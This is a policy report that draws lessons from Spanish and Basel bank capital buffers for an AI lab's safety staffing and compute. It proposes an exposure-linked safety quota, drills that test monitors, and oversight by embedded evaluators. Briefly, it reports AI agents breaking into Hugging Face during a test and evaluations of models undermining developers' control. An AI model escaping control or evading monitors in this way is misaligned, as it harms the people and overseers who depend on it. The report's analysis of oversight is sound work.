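In the crisis, companies could not switch banks so easily. A reserve one percentage point larger raised a bank's credit to companies by 9 percentage points, and raised those companies' employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. One percentage point is a big difference, since the whole system's reserve was only about 0.9% of its assets. The employment estimate is less settled than the credit estimate. The 2012 version of the paper put the effects at 10 points for credit and 2.7 points for employment.

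Two of the four researchers worked at the Bank of Spain, which designed the provisions, but the method is strong enough that this is no reason to dismiss the results. The researchers also report some unflattering ones. The requirement shifted some lending to lenders it affected less or not at all. When the Bank of Spain let banks use more of their reserves in late 2008, the banks with the smallest reserves increased lending most to small and poorly capitalised companies. Jiménez and colleagues note that this is consistent with weak banks gambling on a recovery.

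### Too small for the crisis

The reserve did little to slow Spain's boom. Baudino, Herrera and Restoy (2023) report in *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain* that lending to the construction and property sector grew by 513% between 2000 and 2007. House prices more than doubled.

Spanish banks then had to recognise €290 billion of losses on their assets between 2008 and 2014, according to Funcas, a Spanish economic research foundation. The €26 billion reserve covered about 9% of that. Baudino and colleagues put the financial cost of the crisis at around €80 billion, of which the state paid slightly less than three quarters.

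The reserve still saved some public money. Trucharte and Saurina calculate that the banks that later needed rescuing had built up €7 billion in the reserve, which the state would otherwise have had to supply. That assumes these banks would not have kept the money in some other form, which seems reasonable because they were growing as fast as they could.

The size of the reserve depended on a historical average, which the Bank of Spain had calibrated on the credit cycle before Spain joined the euro. That cycle included the 1993 recession, which was far milder than what followed. A formula can therefore build reserves without relying on anyone to be worried, but still be based on an optimistic estimate of how bad a downturn can get.

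A bigger version of the same rule might have worked better, but the Basel formula caps the buffer at 2.5%. Spain's credit-to-GDP gap averaged about 20 points in 2004 and 42 in 2007. The formula would have set the buffer at the cap in both years, although the danger was much greater in 2007. National authorities may go above 2.5%, but foreign authorities don't have to apply the extra amount to their own banks.

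### What happened in 2020

The pandemic was the first time many countries released Basel buffers at once. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. Sweden cut its buffer rate from 2.5% to zero. Spain and the United States had set theirs at zero, so they had nothing to release.

In 2020 the authorities released the buffers within weeks, before banks had reported large losses, which answered one of the main doubts about the system. Repullo and Saurina had predicted that supervisors would do "too little too late" in a downturn, because a supervisor who fears bank failures is reluctant to lower requirements just when failures become more likely.

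It is less clear whether banks used this freedom. In *Caution: do not cross!*, Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank (2022) examined euro area loan records and found that banks with little capital above their required level lent less to companies than other banks did. Those banks were allowed to dip into their remaining buffers, but seemed unwilling to. Likely reasons are that doing so would have restricted their dividends and bonuses, and that investors might have taken it as a sign of weakness.

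This evidence concerns requirements that stayed in place more than those that authorities removed. If anything, it supports releasing buffers explicitly, because banks treat a reserve they are merely permitted to use as part of the minimum. But investors can undermine a release. Jiménez and colleagues found weaker effects in Spain at banks with many bad loans, perhaps because markets demanded more capital from those banks than regulators did.

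The pandemic didn't test whether the buffers were large enough. Governments guaranteed loans and paid wages on a huge scale, so banks lost much less than they had feared.

### When the gap misleads

Economists have criticised the credit-to-GDP gap since the Basel Committee chose it. One problem is that authorities estimate the trend from past data alone, and a long boom raises it, so some excessive borrowing comes to look normal. Britain's trend rose by 0.3 points a quarter in early 1999 and by 2.2 points a quarter in mid-2009. After a bust, the inflated trend can stay above actual borrowing for many years. Japan's gap was still negative in 2008, sixteen years after its banking crisis began. If a new boom had started there, the formula would have been slow to respond.

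The Basel Committee concedes that the trend is purely statistical and misses turning points, and it tells authorities to form their own view of how much borrowing is sustainable. This advice is sensible, but it reintroduces the human judgement that the formula was meant to limit.

Repullo and Saurina argue that the gap often moves the wrong way. They compared it with economic growth in seven large economies from 1986 to 2009. In six of them the gap tended to be larger when growth was lower, with correlations from −0.06 in Germany to −0.58 in Britain. The exception was the United States, at +0.30, though the correlation there was also negative with another measure of credit. Regulators who followed the gap mechanically would therefore tend to demand more capital in recessions and less in good years.

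In the British table, the credit-to-GDP gap was larger than ever in early 2009, while the economy was shrinking, because companies were still drawing on credit lines they had arranged earlier and GDP, the ratio's denominator, was falling. Repullo and Saurina suggest using credit growth instead, which had an average correlation of +0.51 with economic growth in the same countries.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* replies to critics. It accepts that many of their points have merit but argues that some misunderstand the buffer's purpose, which is to prepare banks for banking crises, which are much rarer than recessions. A small credit-to-GDP gap in a year of healthy growth does not mean the measure has failed if no crisis is coming. Across many countries and crises, the gap has been a robust single warning sign.

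Both sides are largely right, because they are talking about different decisions. The gap performed well as a signal to build the buffer in Britain between 2004 and 2007. It would have been useless as a signal to release the buffer, and the Basel Committee never recommended it for that. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, also found that in a sample of EU countries, the gap was not always the best guide to how much capital banks would need to cover unexpected losses.

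### Supervisors can be myopic too

Supervisors, like bankers, grow calmer in good years. Baudino and colleagues report that Spanish and international institutions had documented the excess debt and overpriced houses well before 2008, but usually expected these problems to shrink gradually. Apparently no analysis predicted the sharp correction that came.

Their optimism lasted past the start of the crisis. In an early 2011 review, the FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, credited Spain's "sound supervision" and its dynamic provisions with helping its banks through the first phase. In mid-2012 Spain asked its European partners for money to rescue its banks. The provisions had helped with the early losses, but that success may have reassured people about larger ones.

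Guttentag's co-author Richard Herring called provisions like Spain's "a partial answer to disaster myopia" in the title of a 2017 article. "Partial" seems right, because the formula made banks save when they saw no reason to, but people who shared much of the bankers' outlook chose its numbers.

Politics can weaken a reserve even when supervisors see the danger. Raising requirements during a boom makes loans more expensive for voters who are enjoying it, and if the policy works, nobody sees how much worse the crisis would have been. Baudino and colleagues describe the Bank of Spain's measures before the crisis as innovative but "too timid". They add that Spain's savings banks, which lent heavily to the property sector, were vulnerable to capture by political interests.

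A reserve can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with politics or complacency. In 2005, in the middle of the boom, Spain revised its formula to fit new international accounting rules, which slightly loosened the requirement for most banks.

The Basel Committee tries to discourage inaction by requiring authorities to publish the figure the formula gives and explain their own decision, even when they decide to do nothing. This makes inaction more awkward but doesn't prevent it, because a confident explanation is easy to write during a boom.

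### A reserve for ordinary years

Many countries have responded by setting the buffer above zero even when risks are neither low nor high, which regulators call a positive neutral rate. This gives authorities a buffer to release even if they don't recognise a boom in time or can't convince others that one is under way.

The rate also helps with shocks that no credit indicator could predict, such as a pandemic. Authorities that had adopted such a rate told the Basel Committee that they valued this, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

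By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the positive neutral approach, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*. The Philippines introduced a version in May 2026, in which increases require twelve months' notice and cuts take effect immediately (RegAlert, 2026). Hungary's central bank, the MNB (2026), decided in March 2026 to keep its buffer rate at 1%, which it considers right for a neutral environment. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* leaves the approach optional and does not assess whether it is better than other tools.

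The drawback is that a reserve that is nearly always in place responds less to danger. Most of the European authorities expect the approach to help them reach their peak buffer earlier, but not to make that peak higher. Hungary's central bank, for example, noted rising risks in the property market and still saw no case for going above 1%. It may well be right, but a country that treats its neutral rate as enough could enter the next boom with the same problem as Spain, whose reserve was built in time but was too small.

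No severe banking crisis has yet tested a positive neutral rate. The case for it rests on the failures of slower methods and on the quick release of buffers in 2020.

### Which design features the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for building the reserve before losses appear. Spanish companies could replace lost credit in good years but not in the crisis, so they lost little when banks set capital aside and benefited a lot when banks later used it.

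A measure of exposure should trigger building the buffer, and a minimum buffer should apply even when that measure is low. In Britain and Spain, exposure grew while losses stayed small. The minimum protects against a faulty trend estimate and against shocks from elsewhere, as in Germany and Japan.

Releasing the reserve needs a separate trigger, because the credit-to-GDP gap stays high long after a crisis has begun. The release should also be explicit, because a rule that only permits banks to use the reserve in an emergency can leave it unused. In 2020, banks were reluctant to use reserves that were technically available.

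The Spanish system's worst failure was that its reserve was too small, and a formula based on the last cycle will repeat that failure whenever the next one is more severe. Someone has to ask how large a loss could be, even if the records contain nothing like it, and the cap on the reserve should not stop it from growing while exposure doubles. Preferably, the people who set these numbers should not be those who benefit from keeping them low.

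Finally, a reserve can't replace supervision of what banks do with their money. Baudino and colleagues conclude that supervisors also need the power to make a bank change an unsustainable business or poor management. Spain's savings banks set aside the required provisions and kept lending to property developers. A lab could meet a fixed quota for safety work while taking on risks the quota wasn't meant to cover.

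## How could a lab's safety capacity be made to grow while nothing goes wrong?

A lab could set the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety according to how much harm its systems could do. The share would then rise as the systems became more dangerous, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The rule below is an original proposal for doing this. No lab or regulator has tried it, and its numbers are illustrative.

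The rule borrows from banks' countercyclical buffers the idea of tying the build-up of reserves to a measured quantity, because people worry less in quiet years. A fixed promise would not have the same effect. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time, so the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI grew. Outsiders also had no way to check whether the team received the promised computing power.

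### A floor and an add-on

The lab measures its exposure and its safety capacity at least once a year, with both set at 100 at the start. The shortfall is how far capacity has fallen behind exposure:

shortfall = 1 − capacity / exposure

The shortfall determines the minimum share of staff, and of computing power, that the lab must give to safety:

- shortfall of 10% or less: 10%
- shortfall between 10% and 50%: 10% plus an add-on of 5 × (shortfall − 10) / 40 percentage points
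- shortfall of 50% or more: 15%

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety. In a year it grows to 1,600 employees, 160 of them in safety, and its safety capacity rises to 160. Its exposure doubles to 200 because its models are more capable and more people use them. Capacity now falls short of exposure by 1 − 160/200 = 20%. The add-on is 5 × 10/40 = 1.25 percentage points, which raises the safety share from 10% to 11.25% of employees, or 180 people. If capacity grows in proportion, it reaches 180 and the shortfall drops to about 10%.

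If the lab calculated the shortfall from its actual spending, the shortfall at the next measurement would be only 10%, the add-on would disappear, and the lab could go back to 160 safety staff. The lab should therefore calculate the shortfall as if it had spent only the 10% floor. The table continues the example on that basis, with exposure doubling every year and the lab growing by 60%.

| Year | Exposure | Capacity at the floor | Shortfall at the floor | Required share | Shortfall with the add-on |
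|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 20% | 11.25% | 10% |
| 2 | 400 | 256 | 36% | 13.25% | 15% |
| 3 | 800 | 410 | 49% | 14.85% | 24% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 655 | 59% | 15% | 39% |

The add-on slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and the lab reaches the cap by the fourth year. The cap on banks' buffers has the same problem. Raising the lab's cap would help for a while, but no share of a lab's resources can keep up forever with exposure that grows faster than the lab.

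The rule therefore also needs to stop the lab from increasing its exposure once the shortfall at the floor passes 50%, until capacity catches up. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* contains a stricter version, which pairs each measure of danger with a measure of control. A lab that can't reach the required level of control must put development on hold. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill requires a certain level of security.

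The 10% floor may be too low for computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes 20% as much computing power as the model itself uses. At that rate, monitoring models that use half of a lab's computing power would take up the whole 10% and leave nothing for safety research. The 10% floor for staff is hard to compare with current practice without published figures.

### Measuring exposure

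A simple exposure index multiplies agent-hours by a capability weight. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour. The weight estimates how much harm an agent of a given ability could do in an hour if its safeguards failed. If agent-hours grow by 60% and the weight by 25%, exposure doubles (1.6 × 1.25 = 2).

Labs can count agent-hours from their computing records. The count has to include tests and internal use as well as customer use, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught that incident, which happened much earlier in development.

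The capability weight is much harder to measure, and any weight chosen now would be partly a guess. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the evaluator METR still hoped to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control and a better understanding of how test scores relate to real-world ability.

A lab could manipulate both numbers. It could run faster agents that do the same work in fewer hours, so the index should also count the computing power they use. It could move agents to a partner's servers, so the index should include every copy of the lab's models that the lab can track. And it could choose tests that its models do badly on, which is a reason to let an outsider choose them.

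A lab can also mislead with a number that is technically correct. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled its research speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A sliding scale reduces the temptation to stay just under a threshold. Under the proposed rule, reporting a shortfall of 19% instead of 21% would save a lab only a quarter of a percentage point.

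Surveys of staff are a poor basis for the index. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### Measuring capacity

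The capacity index has three parts: safety staff, computing power for monitoring, and incident-response cover. Cover could mean the share of running agents that someone on call has the skill and authority to stop within 30 minutes. Each part starts at 100, and the index equals the lowest of the three.

Suppose staff have risen to 160, monitoring to 190 and cover to 170. The index is 160, the lowest of the three, because the parts depend on each other. An alarm achieves little if nobody has the time to investigate it or the authority to act on it. An average would be 173, and the lab could raise it by buying more of whatever was cheapest.

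These measure what a lab spends, though, and spending can grow without making anyone safer. Drills would show whether the spending works. Without warning the staff, an outside team could make an agent break a rule, then time how long they take to notice and stop it. If staff used to catch 80% of these violations within a day and now catch 60%, the index should fall in proportion, from 160 to 120.

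Drills like this are feasible. OpenAI has said that METR recently helped it stress-test its monitors and that the two have provisionally agreed to another assessment. Managers could still cheat by warning staff or training the monitors on old drills, so the outsider should choose the timing and keep changing the violations.

### Staff are not capital

The analogy with banking is weakest on hiring. A bank with a year's notice can usually build up capital by keeping its profits or selling shares, but a lab can't count on finding 20 experienced safety researchers in a year, and new recruits need time to learn its systems.

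Governments already struggle to hire AI experts. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice called the market for world-class AI talent interested in government work "extremely tight". They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using headhunters, paying more than government usually does and hiring faster. Labs can pay more than governments, but they compete with one another for many of the same people.

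A lab should therefore apply the rule to the exposure it expects next year instead of waiting for the shortfall. Labs can do this because they plan large training runs in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing most risk management before the final training run, partly because some protections take a long time to build and partly because deadlines later create pressure to compromise.

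Safety researchers held in reserve need useful work in ordinary weeks, such as research and checking other teams' tests, along with regular practice for emergencies. If they had nothing to do for three years, they would lose their skills or resign.

Releasing the reserve also has to mean something different. A bank regulator releases a buffer by lowering the requirement. If a lab copied that literally, it could cut its safety staff or relax its tests in the middle of an emergency. For a lab, release should mean using what it has set aside:

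- Safety researchers stop their long-term projects and work on the incident.
- Computing power for safety experiments goes to searching records and running extra monitors.
- Launches move back, using spare weeks that the lab left in its schedule.

A lab can train its other safety staff to help in emergencies without changing the tests that a model must pass before release. Suppose 40 of the lab's 160 safety staff usually handle monitoring and incidents. If 100 of the others have trained for emergencies, the lab can have 140 people working on a problem the same day. In August 2026, OpenAI had to improvise by moving staff onto security and safety after the break-in.

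A severe alarm or an actual incident, rather than the shortfall, should trigger the release. The lab also needs a deadline, perhaps six months, for returning people to their projects. Otherwise repeated emergencies could keep them from the research that the lab needs to make its next models safe.

### What European law requires

EU law comes closest to requiring companies to commit resources to safety, but it sets no minimum amount. The AI Act imposes extra obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice explains one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission could enforce the obligations from 2 August 2026.

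Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise that their management will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for large-scale risks. The chapter lists staff, money, access to information, and computing power, which is roughly how this report defines safety capacity. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

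A strict reading of "appropriate" implies that resources should grow as models become more dangerous, even without an accident. But a company decides what is appropriate, at least until the Commission objects, and a lab that had become complacent could honestly call a small safety team appropriate. The proposed rule would replace the company's judgment with a number that someone else could check.

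The chapter assigns risk oversight to a board committee or independent body, and makes the executives who run research and products responsible for managing the risks they create. A separate executive supports and monitors their risk management and must not also run research or product development. That would rule out reporting lines like those of NASA's safety offices before Challenger. Internal audit or a similar function then checks whether the whole system is adequate.

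The chapter gives examples of signs of a good risk culture but doesn't strictly require them. They include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company doesn't dismiss, demote or badly evaluate people for giving the authorities information about large-scale risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. That sign wouldn't clearly cover someone who talked to an outside evaluator, which is part of what the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they were punished for.

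Companies must also provide enough resources to track and report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, or two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. Reports must include any relevant patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses. This gives risk controllers some work in quiet years, but the amount depends on the number of incidents, so it may shrink when nothing seems to go wrong.

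### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, outsiders have been working inside two frontier labs, which is the nearest thing so far to an independent check on safety capacity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

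Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where government examiners may work permanently inside a large bank. The comparison makes METR look more independent than it is, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank can't send one away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with people from the labs.

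METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

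OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception |
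| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |

In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

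The limits on talking to staff matter most for the claim about selection, because computer records don't show influence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees approach Apollo's assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could see the company's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

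A cautious employee who had lost influence would find it hard to tell an assessor about it in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. Both judgements seem fair. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits publicly as essential to the deal. That right makes it easier to see what a later agreement should fix.

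According to their organisers, the four assessments at OpenAI cover models, tests and monitors. None covers how many safety staff the company has, how long they stay or whether they can stop a release. Adding those questions would take little extra work, since the assessors are already at the company, and would carry little commercial risk, since headcounts are much less valuable to a rival than training methods.

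### Who should set the numbers, and who should check them?

Each of the possible supervisors has a serious weakness:

| Who | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's executives | They have all the data | They benefit from a low requirement |
| The board | It can overrule executives | It depends on them for information |
| An outside assessor | It has technical skill and can compare labs | The lab can restrict or end its access |
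| A regulator | It has legal power over every lab it covers | It has few technical staff |

The best arrangement would probably have a regulator set the floor, the add-on and the definitions, so that the same rule applied to competing labs. Each lab would collect its own data, and an outside assessor would check the data and run the drills. Each lab's board would publish the shortfall every year and explain what the lab was doing about it.

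Outside assessors have some experience collecting this kind of data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several labs gave METR non-public information on what their best internal models could do and how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and intends to repeat the assessment regularly, as an annual index would require. However, METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the labs approved.

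Money is less of an obstacle than it was. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Independence is harder to secure, because labs choose their own assessors and negotiate what the assessors may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes the labs' fear that assessors could carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar assessors from working at two labs at once. That would protect secrets but make it harder for the same people to compare labs. A regulator could reduce the labs' influence by assigning assessors to them and paying for the work with a levy on all labs.

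Regulators are not ready to do everything themselves. When the EU's code came out, the experts who had led work on its safety chapter wanted the responsible unit in the Commission's AI Office to grow to 100 people. They complained that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, which left nobody responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI. A regulator this stretched could enforce a published formula more easily than it could judge each lab's safety work from scratch. It could also grow complacent, as Spain's bank supervisors did, so it should have to publish its reasons whenever it lowered a number.

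### Relabelled staff, wasted money and careless rivals

A lab could most easily satisfy the rule by renaming people, for example by calling engineers who make its chatbot more polite "safety staff" and reaching 11.25% without hiring anyone. A strict definition would help, such as one that counts only people who spend most of their time finding or containing dangerous behaviour and whose managers don't run a product. An assessor could interview a random sample of them to check. Drills are the better protection, because renamed engineers would not catch more planted violations. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks, and a quota would be especially prone to that.

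The rule could also waste a lot of money if the danger is small. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on staff and computing power. The floor costs $1 billion, and an add-on of 1.25 points costs $125 million. If a serious incident would do $50 billion of harm, the add-on pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.25 percentage points, while the floor has to lower it by 2 points. If the yearly chance was 0.1% to begin with, neither could pay for itself by preventing such incidents.

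But a few years without an accident can't show that the chance is one in a thousand, and the harm could be far more than $50 billion. Some safety work also pays for itself, since customers value an agent that stays within its instructions. The add-on is easier to defend than the floor because it shrinks as capacity catches up, and falls to zero once capacity is no more than 10% behind exposure. A regulator should be able to lower the floor if drills and tests go well for years, but not just because no accident has happened.

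Competition is the most serious difficulty. Suppose a careful lab gives 11.25% of its computing power to safety and a rival with the same total gives 2%. The rival has about 10% more left for everything else (98/88.75 = 1.10). If both labs' computing power doubles every year, the careful lab reaches any given amount of non-safety computing power about seven weeks after its rival. At the 15% cap, the delay is about eleven weeks. A lab could bear that delay on its own, though its investors would notice.

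The ban on adding exposure once the shortfall passes 50% could cost far more, and a lab is unlikely to keep to it while its competitors advance. Anthropic has already dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A single lab could therefore adopt the floor and the add-on, but the ban probably needs a law or an agreement between labs. Some groundwork for both exists. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The EU's obligations cover anyone who offers the most advanced models there, including foreign companies, much as a country's buffer rate covers foreign banks that lend there. Neither would stop a lab that stayed out of the accord and kept its models off the European market.

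## Which rules on pay, promotion and dismissal would keep cautious staff in place?

The best evidence is for rotating people between jobs. Bank staff who expected a colleague to take over their work reported bad news more honestly. The evidence is weaker for making risk controllers independent of the managers they check, and there is very little on whether whistleblower laws keep cautious people in their jobs.

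All of this evidence is by analogy, mostly with banks, and no lab is known to have tested these rules. The rules matter because a lab could meet a quota for safety staff and still promote people who skip checks.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

A promotion committee that knew which risks each person had taken could subtract the average loss from those risks from the person's output, as in the earlier example, where the cautious manager was worth more to the lab than the bold one. The committee would then no longer reward risk-taking in years without incidents.

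To do that, the committee needs a record from before anyone knew the outcome. Whoever approved a release or skipped a check would write down what could go wrong, how likely that was and what they had done about it. Reviewers would later rate the decision without knowing how the release turned out. Hiding the outcome might correct the leniency towards lucky managers that Dillon and Tinsley found, but this is untested.

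The lab could also score people's forecasts. A common method gives each forecast a penalty:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring forecasts against that number works badly for catastrophes. In a year without one, someone who put the chance at 0.01% gets a slightly better score than someone who said 1%, whichever estimate was more accurate.

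The questions should therefore be about events that happen fairly often, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a week. Suppose they succeed 20% of the time. A manager who always says 20% averages a penalty of 0.16, and an overconfident one who always says 5% averages about 0.18. The lab would need about 220 questions, or four to five a week for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, someone who forecasts common failures well may be poor at judging rare ones.

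Reporting a near miss should count in a person's favour, especially if it was their own mistake. People might then report trivial events or even cause some, so the lab should give credit for revealing a new weakness, not for the number of reports. The main drawback of the whole system is the time it takes. People could also learn to write defensive memos, so reviewers should check a sample against the computer records.

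### Paying people after the harm would show

The cheapest pay rule is to stop tying bonuses to release dates. At an American bank, paying commission was enough by itself to lower lending standards. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, people on more permissive pay schemes also rated the same loans as less risky. A badly designed bonus may therefore make risks seem smaller as well as reward staff for taking them.

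Deferral goes further by holding back part of a bonus for years, and clawback lets an employer reclaim money it has already paid. Since 2015, British rules have required large banks to be able to claw back senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years. In October 2025 the regulators cut the time that the most senior bankers must wait for their full bonus from eight years to four. They wanted to make British banks more competitive, but one would also expect this kind of loosening 17 years after a crisis.

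The British rules show that long deferral is workable, but they are poor evidence that it reduces risk, because regulators also made banks hold more capital after 2008. The Indian experiment provides more direct but less encouraging evidence. When payment was delayed by three months, rewards for good lending had less effect on how carefully officers screened, so deferral can weaken good incentives as well as bad ones.

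Holding back bonuses also does little to deter people from taking rare but serious risks if they lose the money only after harm occurs. Suppose a manager earns a $300,000 bonus, and the lab holds back half for five years and cancels it after a serious incident. If the manager's shortcuts create a 1% chance of an incident each year, the chance over five years is 4.9%, and the manager's expected loss is about $7,400. If the lab instead cancels the money whenever an auditor finds a concealed shortcut, and auditors find 30% of them, the expected loss is $45,000. Pay should therefore depend mainly on whether someone broke the rules or hid a risk. That is also easier to establish than who caused an accident when hundreds of people worked on the model.

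Five years would outlast most models' commercial use, though a stolen copy could do harm later.

Shares in the company differ from deferred pay because they gain value from successful launches, and employees may be able to sell them before a shock. They can also keep people quiet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after media coverage. A lab should never make pay that someone has already earned depend on silence.

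Deferred pay can also trap cautious people. A safety researcher who would lose two years' bonuses by resigning over a release has a strong reason to stay and say nothing, so people who resign should keep their deferred pay unless they broke the rules. Deferral has less hold on bold managers with good outside options, because a rival that wants to hire them can replace whatever they forfeit. Clawback is harder to escape, because they still owe the money after changing jobs.

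### Rotation and bad news

The strongest study is *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 companies at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and then rated how likely it was to repay. An officer who reported that a company was in trouble was therefore also admitting that the loan might have been a mistake.

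The bank recommended that no officer stay with a company for more than three years. A pairing that had lasted 34 months had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Officers could anticipate this, and the date depended only on when the pairing began, not on the company's health.

Ratings got less informative during the first two years. By the end of the second year, companies with the second-best rating were no more likely to default than those with the best, after adjusting for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers had started to downgrade companies that were in trouble.

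Two checks make it unlikely that the companies themselves had changed. A computer also rated them, using accounts and repayment records that officers had little power to alter, and its ratings showed no such pattern. Officers who ended up keeping their companies also became more honest, so the threat of a handover was enough to change their behavior.

Hertzberg and colleagues also found that an officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed 15% fewer companies. If a successor revealed the problem instead, the damage to the original officer's career was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no penalty.

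A lab could keep a risk file for each major model, listing its known weaknesses, skipped tests and unexplained alarms, and make one person responsible for it. Each quarter the lab would reassign a randomly chosen third of the files to new people, so the chance of someone keeping the same file for a year would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. This would make it harder to build a career on hiding problems. Nothing that a new owner reported in the first few months would count against them, so it would be safer to report bad news.

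*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) points out that rotation can make people work less hard when nobody can verify what they knew. If a loan fails after a handover, the loan officer and the successor can each blame the other. Much of what a safety researcher knows is similarly hard to verify, such as a sense that a model behaves oddly under pressure. The lab would have to get people to write such impressions down, and would still lose some knowledge at every handover, as the Brazilian banks with high turnover seem to have done.

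Regular handovers may also have little effect on senior staff. The oldest quarter of the loan officers did not change their ratings when a handover approached, presumably because their reputations were already secure. Even a quarterly handover might have come too late at OpenAI in 2026, where the warnings began only about six weeks before the break-in.

### Who can dismiss a risk controller?

Under the Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles for banks, the board or its risk committee should approve a chief risk officer's dismissal, pay and budget. The bank should also announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

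A lab could go slightly further and let only a board committee dismiss its head of safety. The rule should also cover anyone on the safety staff who has formally objected to a release or test in the past year, because the people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were not heads of safety. The lab could still suspend someone's access to its systems the same day, and the committee would hear both sides within 30 days.

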